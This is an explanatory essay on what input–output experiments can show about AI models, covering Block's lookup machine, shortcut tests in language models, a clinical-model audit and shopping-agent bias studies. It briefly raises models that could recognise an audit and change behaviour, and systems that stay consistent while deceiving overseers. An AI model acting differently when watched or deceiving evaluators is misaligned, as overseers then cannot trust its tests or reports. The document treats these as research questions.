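Moore's rival machines would eventually behave differently, so a longer experiment could always tell any two of them apart. But some different mechanisms always behave the same way. One lending program might store an applicant's income in dollars and reject anyone below $30,000. Another might store the logarithm of the income and reject anyone below the logarithm of 30,000. The two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant.

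Psychologists disagreed about whether people who imagine an object use something like a picture or something like a written description. In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't settle this, because each theory combines a representation with a process that works on it, and a difference in one can make up for a difference in the other.

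Suppose the first theory has a representation *r* and a process *T*. A second theory stores *r*′ = *f*(*r*) instead, where *f* is any translation that can be reversed. Give it the process

*T*′(*r*′) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*r*′))).

This process translates the new representation back into the old one, applies the original process, and translates the result into the new one. If both theories also turn their results into actions in equivalent ways, they predict the same behaviour. In the lending example, *f* is the logarithm.

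The second process may be much more complicated than the first, which is a reason to prefer the simpler theory. It may also take longer, so psychologists can sometimes use response times as further evidence. Response times are less useful for a hosted language model, because they also depend on how busy the company's computers are.

The bank has no reason to care whether its model uses dollars or logarithms, but such differences matter when someone claims that a system works the way a person does. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise such claims about Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that a model trained to match people's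 choices will naturally do so, whether or not it works as people do. On one standard learning task, they found that other language models could fit people's choices about as well when given only a description of the task to consult.

Centaur's internal activity became more similar to people's brain activity during training, but this didn't settle the matter either, because Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models that hadn't had this training.

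Block used a more extreme example to argue that behaviour can't establish intelligence. Programmers write down every conversation two people could type in an hour, as long as one side's replies all make sense, and store them in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

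An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences. With 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects his argument on other grounds, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process.

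For a real model, the table would be too large for any computer to store, so a model that answers a wide range of new questions well can't be looking up all its answers. It might still have memorised some, as GPT-3 may have done with the card puzzle. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and table look-up don't explain everything these models do, and that internal representations drive some of their behaviour. On Yetman's account, an internal state counts as a representation if, among other things, the system uses the information it carries and the state helps to cause the behaviour. To check this, researchers will probably have to alter the state and see what changes.

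### Ability and performance

A test measures how a system performs under certain conditions. Linguists distinguish this performance from competence, the underlying ability. Noam Chomsky claims that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although in practice they get bored, run out of memory or die. Block agrees that people probably have this unlimited capacity, which his machine lacks. But describing it requires separating people's language abilities from their memory and motivation, which already takes a theory of what is inside them.

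A language model might multiply two large numbers incorrectly when it has to answer at once, but correctly when it can write out the steps. Whether it "can multiply" depends on which conditions we think are fair. A researcher can remove possible obstacles one at a time, for example by letting the model write out more steps or by rewording the question. If the model then solves many new problems, she knows that it can multiply under those conditions. If it keeps failing, she can't rule out that another prompt would have worked.

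In safety testing, one clear success can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but no number of failures proves that it isn't. Repeated failures are still evidence, especially when skilled testers have tried hard to get the model to succeed.

### Ruling out explanations

Researchers usually need to test only a few plausible explanations, not every conceivable mechanism, and a well-chosen input can show that one of them is wrong. Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant in both games, but we could discover the trick without looking inside his head by having him play only one grandmaster, because he would then have no moves to copy.

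Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen used the same approach on language models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). The models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they did well on the standard test. They might have been using the structure of the sentences, or they might have been answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut works surprisingly often, so a good score was compatible with both explanations.

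McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence pairs on which the two explanations disagree.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the doctor. | Yes | Yes |
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | No | Yes |
| The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | No | Yes |

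On pairs like the last two, the four tested models usually answered "yes" and did much worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that they did not reliably use sentence structure. A habit of saying "yes" can't be the whole explanation, because a model with that habit would have failed the standard test.

The results don't prove that the models used exactly this shortcut. In the last pair, for instance, "the actor danced" also appears as an unbroken phrase in the first sentence, so a model might look for phrases instead of separate words. McCoy and colleagues included different types of pair partly to separate such possibilities. They found that the models did much better on these pairs after training on similar examples, which suggests that the original training data had encouraged the shortcut. Researchers can test today's far more capable models for shortcuts in the same way.

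Goals are harder to identify from behaviour, because someone can always propose a more specific one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse heading for cheese in a maze. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they think methods based on a model's internals have the same difficulty.

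Their conclusion seems too strong for many practical purposes. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse still goes to it, we can reject the idea that it only wants cheese. There will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested, such as whether it would prefer fresh bread, but we may not need to test them.

### An audit of medical models

Inputs and outputs can reveal a great deal under the right conditions. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used them to study models that predict what will happen to stroke patients. These were four common kinds of statistical model rather than language models. They included neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Every model used the same 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was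 conscious.

Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large medical trial and made three copies of each. They planted one flaw in each copy, giving 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as patients over a certain age with high blood pressure. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible jump in risk at a certain input value. Most of the flaws were large. For example, a patient in an underestimated group with a predicted risk of 50% in the clean model would get 27% in the flawed copy.

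GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to query the model with any number of invented patients and get back the exact log-odds of a bad outcome, but it couldn't see the model's internals. It had to describe the model with a formula, called a surrogate, and list any problems it found.

When Liu and Yang tested the surrogates on patients from later in the trial, the surrogates reproduced nearly all the variation in the models' predictions (mean R² 0.976). A simpler formula fitted by a standard method scored 0.959. Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this is effectively 23 of 24 flaws. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

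Astra reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance.

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Real, but smaller than the test required | 412 |
| True for some patients but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failures were therefore real effects that were too small to meet the test's threshold, and Astra had often reported how small they were. Sorting through them would still take up an auditor's time, especially since Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. On the flawed models, it almost always listed the planted flaw first.

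The success is also less impressive because a program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. They had designed it to look for those three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. Astra didn't have the list, but its instructions named the same three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

This is harder to do with a language model. The stroke models' inputs were 25 numbers with known meanings, while a prompt is free text, and the researcher has to decide which of its features might matter. The stroke models also behaved mostly in simple ways, since a formula with 42 terms could describe them well. A language model's response to one phrase may depend on almost anything else in its context.

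The numerical outputs were an even bigger advantage. One query gave the exact log-odds for a patient. Someone who sees only a language model's written decisions has to estimate the log-odds from repeated samples. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 400 samples if the model rejects an applicant half the time, and about 10,000 if it rejects him 1% of the time. The stroke models also couldn't recognise an audit and change their behaviour.

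The bank is in a better position than someone studying an open-ended chatbot. If it always uses the same instructions and a form with 20 fixed entries, its inputs are much like those of the stroke models. It might then be able to build an accurate surrogate for ordinary applications, but it would need many more queries and should expect surprises wherever applicants can write freely.

### Predicting a decision and explaining it

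An accurate surrogate predicts what a model will do, but it doesn't necessarily show how the model does it. Astra used the same kind of formula to describe neural networks and decision trees, which calculate predictions in very different ways. Its formulas had a median of 128 terms, so a doctor who read one might not understand why a patient's predicted risk was high.

A good description of a model also doesn't explain the world. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that didn't match established risk factors. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random. Most of the 601 may accurately describe patterns the models learned from noise.

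Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses a similar gap in research that uses language models to account for people's decisions. A model may correctly predict a choice and give a plausible reason for it without finding the real one. Wang argues that anyone who claims to explain a decision should specify what they are explaining and give evidence that a weaker account couldn't match. For example, a test can't establish an explanation if a system that first predicts the choice and then makes up a reason would do equally well on it.

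The same standard works for decisions made by language models. In the first loan example, a poor postcode might have predicted rejection well, but it didn't explain the rejection, since changing the postcode alone made almost no difference. When the researcher raised the applicant's income, the model usually accepted him. This result gives one kind of explanation, because it identifies a change that usually leads to a different decision.

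She could tell the applicant that the model would probably have accepted him if his income had been $10,000 higher. But she would have to vary both his income and the size of the loan, and rule out other rules that fit the same decisions, before she could tell him that the model rejected him because it compared the two. Similarly, the single belief that predicted models' answers about kidney disease well doesn't show how the models arrived at those answers.

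## How do these experiments compare with experiments on people?

Suppose the bank also employs a human loan officer and wants to know whether postcode affects his decisions. A researcher could show him the same application twice, changing only the postcode. But he might recognise it, guess what she was testing and repeat his first answer to seem consistent. She certainly couldn't show it to him a hundred times. Experiments on language models don't have this problem, though they have others that experiments on people mostly avoid.

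### The same subject under both conditions

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains the basic difficulty. Let *u* be the person or thing under study, which he calls a unit. Let *Y*ₜ(*u*) be its response if it receives a treatment, and *Y*꜀(*u*) its response if it receives something else instead. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*).

Once a unit has received a treatment, we can't observe how it would have responded without it. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course. We can test her at the end, but we'll never know what she would have scored after a year on the ordinary course.

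Researchers can get round this problem statistically by assigning many children to the two courses at random and comparing the averages. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance variation, so the difference between the averages estimates the average effect. But the average effect may not match the effect on any individual. If a badge raises the share of shoppers who choose a kettle by 10 percentage points, it may have made every shopper slightly more likely to choose it, or persuaded one in ten and had no effect on the rest. Holland points out that if we care about a particular unit, the average may be irrelevant however carefully we estimate it.

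The other way is to test the same unit twice. We then have to assume that the unit would respond in the same way whenever we tested it, and that the first test doesn't change how it responds to the second. We make both assumptions whenever we flick a light switch to see what it does. They are much less safe for the loan officer, who remembers the first application.

A language model comes close to meeting both. The weights of a fixed version don't change between requests, and a new conversation contains nothing from the last one. Because the model's answers vary at random, the researcher compares two distributions instead of two single answers. When she raised the applicant's income and rejections fell from 90% to 12%, she measured the effect of income on this model's treatment of this application, without averaging over a population.

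She still can't see what one particular answer would have been with the other income, but she seldom needs to. She also has to assume that the model stayed the same throughout. Holland stresses that such assumptions are usually untestable, and this one largely is for a hosted model. Someone with her own copy of the weights can check that the file hasn't changed.

Holland also restricts what can count as a cause. He holds that schooling can cause a child's test score but her race or gender can't, because she could have had different schooling and still been the same unit. In an experiment on the bank's model, the unit is the model and the treatment is a word on the form. The researcher can change that word, so she can learn how the word "female" affects the model's decision. Researchers who show employers invented CVs learn much the same thing about employers' decisions.

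### Fatigue, history and cost

Unlike people, models don't get tired or bored during a long experiment. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* therefore dropped a plan to give models up to 30 choices in a row, the most used in an earlier study of when people start answering carelessly. Such a long series would only have tested how well the models handle a long context.

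People also arrive with a lifetime of experience that the researcher can't control. She can't control a model's training either, but it is the same in every trial, and she can choose everything that comes after it. She can even save a conversation halfway through and continue it in two different ways, whereas two groups of people would have had different conversations up to that point. For example, to find out how a service assistant responds to an apology after a long argument with a customer, she can add an apology to one copy of the argument and an insult to another.

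Trials on models are cheaper than trials on people. This is mostly an advantage, but the cost of recruiting people discourages researchers from testing again and again until something looks significant.

### One model is one subject

Collecting ten thousand answers from one model is more like interviewing one person ten thousand times than interviewing ten thousand people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers given in separate conversations may be independent draws from the model's distribution, but they all come from the same weights and the same training. They can reveal a lot about that model, but a researcher who counts them as separate participants will get confidence intervals that are far too narrow for a claim about models in general.

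A model's answers may also vary less than a group of people's. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that this can make trivial effects look important. Suppose an edit raises the average rating on a seven-point scale by 0.1. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the shift is about 0.07 standard deviations, which most psychologists would ignore. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift is one standard deviation.

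Some researchers try to create more subjects by telling a model to answer in the role of many different people. But *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites evidence that a model's answers vary less between these personas than real people's answers do. The team that dropped the 30-choice series also dropped a plan to create up to 10,000 synthetic participants by copying the demographic profiles of real ones. One reason was that rerunning the same prompts through the same model adds no genuine variation between participants.

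A researcher who wants to generalise about models needs many of them, and each counts as one subject. *GYROval* estimates that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Collecting more answers from each model doesn't solve this. The models also aren't a random sample. Nobody has defined the population, developers train on much of the same text, and one company may supply most of a panel.

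None of this matters much to a bank that only wants to know about the one model it uses, but that model may soon be replaced. Psychologists still treat the 1977 experiment with identical stockings as evidence about people, but few would treat GPT-3's performance in 2022 as evidence about GPT-6 Astra. When the bank changes its model, it should repeat at least its most important tests.

### Evidence that people provide and models may not

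Studies of people can use more than the choices themselves. Some of this extra evidence has a rough counterpart in models.

| Evidence from people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Response times, since hard choices usually take longer | The length of the reasoning, or the number of steps an agent takes | Training and effort settings also affect length |
| Eye movements, which show what a person looked at | A log of the pages an agent opened and the parts it scrolled to | The log shows which text the model received, which may not be the text that affected its choice |
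| Real incentives, such as pay that depends on the choices made | A reward described in the prompt | The model may not value the reward, or may treat it as fiction |
| Questionnaires that researchers have checked on many people | The same questionnaires, or new ones written for models | The earlier checks don't carry over |
| Shared biology, which makes one person a guide to others | Similar designs and training data | Models with similar designs can still behave very differently |

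The last two rows are the most serious gaps for an outsider.

Lin collects examples of questionnaires and tests that fail when researchers give them to models. Models have agreed both that they are introverts and that they are extroverts. When researchers grouped personality questions by how similarly models answered them, the groups depended mainly on whether agreeing counted for or against a trait, and hardly at all on which trait the question was about. In another study, changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" changed models' moral judgements.

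These failures make it hard to compare a model's score with a person's. Suppose both score 4 out of 5 for agreeableness. The comparison is meaningful only if a person and a model who are equally agreeable would tend to choose the same answers, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If the model tends to agree with any statement, its 4 may reflect that tendency instead. Lin argues that researchers should establish invariance before they compare average scores. Invariance matters less when they only compare a model with itself, as in the experiments on postcodes and badges, because those experiments measure a choice rather than a trait.

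### People are black boxes too

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, argue in an article for Warwick Business School that the opacity of AI is a familiar problem. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, and we deal with one another without inspecting any of them. We ask for reasons, pose hypothetical questions, and notice contradictions. People's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong, so we check those explanations against what they do. Chater and Myers think we should question AI systems in the same way, both in tests before release and throughout their use.

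Research on human decisions also relies heavily on inputs and outputs. In judgement analysis, a researcher works out how much weight a person gives to each piece of information, or cue. She might ask the loan officer to rate 80 applications from 0 to 100, then fit an equation such as

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × years in current job + error,

choosing the values of *b* that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible. Say she finds that his rating rises by 1.2 points for each extra $1,000 of income and by 1.5 points for each extra year in the job. She can't compare these figures directly, because one is per $1,000 and the other per year, so she multiplies each by the standard deviation of its cue. If that is $15,000 for income and four years for time in the job, the results are 18 points and 6 points. Across these applications, income counts three times as much.

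She has learned this without asking the officer what he cares about or looking inside his head. A conjoint experiment on a model gives the same kind of answer. The equation has the same limits as the average marginal component effect, and might fit nearly as well if the officer looked at income first and considered time in the job only in borderline cases. She can invent applications in which income and time in the job don't rise together, but he may rate only about 80 carefully. A model could rate 8,000, enough to check whether the weight on time in the job changes with income.

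Many respectable studies of people leave the mechanism hidden, so we can't object to behavioural experiments on models just because they do too. But Chater and Myers acknowledge that we understand other people partly because we share their way of thinking, their evolutionary history and their experience of having a body. When the loan officer rejects an applicant, we don't seriously consider that the order of the entries on the form was the reason. We can't dismiss such explanations for a model, so an experiment on a model needs more controls to support the same conclusion.

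Some ways of questioning people also need to be changed for models. If you tell a colleague that he said the opposite yesterday, he can remember what he said and may feel he has to explain himself. A model usually has no record of yesterday's conversation. Within a single conversation, it can make its later answers fit the earlier ones, so asking related questions in separate conversations is a better test of consistency. Chater and Myers add that a consistent system could still deceive us, and that examining its internals remains important for safety.

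### Shoppers and shopping agents

The most direct way to compare models with people is to give both the same choices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* does this with a program called ABxLab, which alters web pages before an AI agent sees them. The agents visited a simulated online shop with two products open in separate tabs, and had to add the better one to the cart within ten actions. They received the text and code of each page but no pictures.

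The researchers made 50 pairs of similar products, such as two headsets or two mirrors. Within each pair, prices differed by at most 50% and customer ratings by at most 10 points out of 100. They tested ten short messages, or nudges, including "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had picked the product as the best of its kind. Each message appeared on the first product, the second, or neither, which gives 1,500 versions of the task. Two further rounds used new pairs with equal ratings, first with their own prices and then with equal prices. Across all rounds, 17 models, ten of them from OpenAI, completed over 80,000 trials.

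The researchers also recruited 30 people, who each made 50 choices between the original pairs. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people and five of the models would choose a product from those pairs.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
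| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| o3 | +13.4 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

The figures are percentage points. Each choice is between two products, so an effect of 10 points means that the favoured product is chosen about 55% of the time and the other 45%. GPT-4.1 Nano's 88.8 means that it chose the product shown first about 94% of the time.

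The four effects averaged about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. But nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did, and three responded less to price. The researchers' conclusion that the agents' biases exceed people's on every dimension they measured therefore does not hold for each effect separately.

The paper also compares the human results with model effects of more than 90 points, but those effects come from the rounds with equal ratings, which no people took part in. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product was 93.2 points when the ratings were equal, but 30.2 with the original pairs. On the pairs that people also saw, the largest model effects were 88.8 points for order, 81.2 for rating, 37.2 for nudges and 34.3 for price.

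The human figures are imprecise too. Of the four effects measured in people, only the effect of the nudges was statistically significant. Even if we treat all 1,500 choices as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points on either side, so the true effect of a higher rating could be anywhere from zero to 10 points, but it is very unlikely to be near GPT-5's 62. Other studies the researchers cite also suggest modest average effects on people. In one, an online furniture shop's sales rose by about 5% when a product's rating went up by half a star.

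### Stronger biases or steadier choices?

A large effect can come from a weak preference if the chooser is consistent, which is why a temperature of zero can exaggerate the effect of a badge. The formula behind the portfolio choices applies here too. If a chooser prefers the cheaper of two products by an amount *d*, and *s* is the amount of randomness in its choices, the chance that it picks the cheaper one is

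1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d* / *s*)).

With *d* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, the chance is 55%, which would appear in the table as an effect of 10 points. If we keep the preference the same and reduce *s* to 0.05, the chance is 98% and the effect is 96 points. The second chooser has the same slight preference about price but acts on it nearly every time.

The researchers ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.1, which removes much of the randomness from each token and would make models look steadier than people. The low temperature can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's reasoning models ran at a temperature of 1 and had some of the largest rating effects.

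The human row is also an average over 30 people, while each other row describes one model. If 55% of people always chose the cheaper product and 45% always chose the more expensive one, perhaps because they took a low price as a sign of poor quality, the average effect would be 10 points even though each person chose consistently. With 50 choices per person, the researchers could have measured each person's response to price only to within about 28 points on either side.

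The rounds with equal ratings suggest that some models follow a simple rule: they choose the option with the higher rating, or the lower price if the ratings are equal, and respond to nudges mainly when the prices are equal too.

| Model | Effect of lower price: original pairs | Equal ratings | Effect of nudge: original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
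| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |

GPT-5 and o3 fit this description well. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, since equal ratings made it respond less to price. (Some of the change may come from the products, because the original round used different pairs.)

Another experiment supports the idea that the models follow a rule. Once one product was clearly cheaper, making the gap larger added little to its chance of being chosen, as you would expect if the models mainly check which price is lower. Six models were also given a description of the user. When the user was described as being on a tight budget, the models chose mainly on price. When the user was described as distrusting experts' recommendations, nudges had almost no effect. The large effects in the main experiment are therefore partly due to the models not having been told what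 the user wants.

But steadiness probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In the formula, more randomness weakens every preference in the same proportion, so a noisy chooser should still rank the features in the same order as a steady one. People responded nearly twice as much to price as to rating, while 15 of the 17 models responded more to rating. The models therefore seem to weight the features differently from people, though the human estimates are too rough for us to be confident how people rank them. As their main statistical check, the researchers fitted a formula much like the one above. It gave similar results but doesn't separate strong preferences from steady ones either.

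A better study would show each person some pairs twice and count how often the choice changes. It could also measure how much extra money a person or a model will pay for a better rating. This amount depends on the ratio of two preferences, so the randomness in their choices cancels out.

A larger effect is not always a worse bias. A genuine recommendation from a careful review site is a good reason to choose a headset, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real benefit to someone buying cheese. But the offer's effect was only somewhat larger for consumable goods than for durable ones (41.9 points against 37.2 in the original round), even though few shoppers need a second of a durable item such as a mirror. By contrast, GPT-4.1 Nano very consistently chose whichever product it saw first, which is a bad way to shop.

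### Similar averages, different choices

If models made the same choices as people, researchers could use them to learn about people. *Multi-dimensional Bias* tested whether they do in September 2026 by repeating six published conjoint studies, which contained 13 experiments in total, on political subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. The researchers gave five models each original participant's demographic details and the options that person had seen, then asked each model to choose as that person would.

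How closely the models matched people depended on what the researchers compared. In all 13 experiments, all five models came close to people in how often the options they chose had a certain feature, such as fluent English in a choice between immigrants. When the researchers compared whole combinations of features, the models' choices differed significantly from people's in 73.3% of 165 runs. No model met the researchers' standard for predicting individual participants' choices in any experiment where the researchers could check this. That standard is demanding, since people don't always repeat their own choices.

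To see how the first two results can both be true, suppose people and a model each choose 100 kettles.

| Kettles chosen | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, with a badge | 40 | 10 |
| Cheap, without a badge | 10 | 40 |
| Expensive, with a badge | 10 | 40 |
| Expensive, without a badge | 40 | 10 |

Among kettles with a badge, people choose the cheap ones more often and the model chooses the expensive ones more often. Comparing one feature at a time would hide this difference and show a perfect match, because in each column half of the chosen kettles are cheap and half have a badge.

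The models often got the direction of an effect right but were much less accurate about its size. Their typical error was frequently more than 5 percentage points, which is about the size of an average effect in well-known conjoint studies of people. For many effects, the differences between models were also larger than ordinary sampling error, whereas changing the temperature usually made little difference. A researcher who used only one model could therefore reach a conclusion that results from another model would contradict.

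Most of the models were old, and the researchers avoided ones that reason at length, so newer models may do better. But all six studies were published before the test, and their results may have been in the models' training data. This should have made the models' answers more like people's, so the researchers regard the agreement they found as an upper limit.

Even if a model's behaviour matched people's completely, that would not show that the same process produced it. *Representation Without Control* discusses the realisation effect, in which people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have made final by selling. Psychologists explain this by saying people keep a kind of mental account for each investment and close it when they sell. But in an experiment on a model, the sale is only described in words, so the model could produce the same pattern by responding to the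 word "sold", without anything like an account.

The shopping experiments raise the same problem. One theory is that people rely on ratings because they have limited time and attention, and a rating saves them the effort of reading. An agent that can read a whole page in an instant may also rely on ratings, but its behaviour needs a different explanation, perhaps the text it learned from or the answers its developers rewarded.

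Changing a task in a way that should matter little to people can sometimes reveal that a model solves it differently than people do. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 could tell that someone held a false belief about an object. GPT-4 was right in 97.5% of cases when the object was in a box and in none when the object was on the box. Lin would also want researchers to alter a model's internals and check that its answers change as the theory predicts before accepting that the model works like a human mind.
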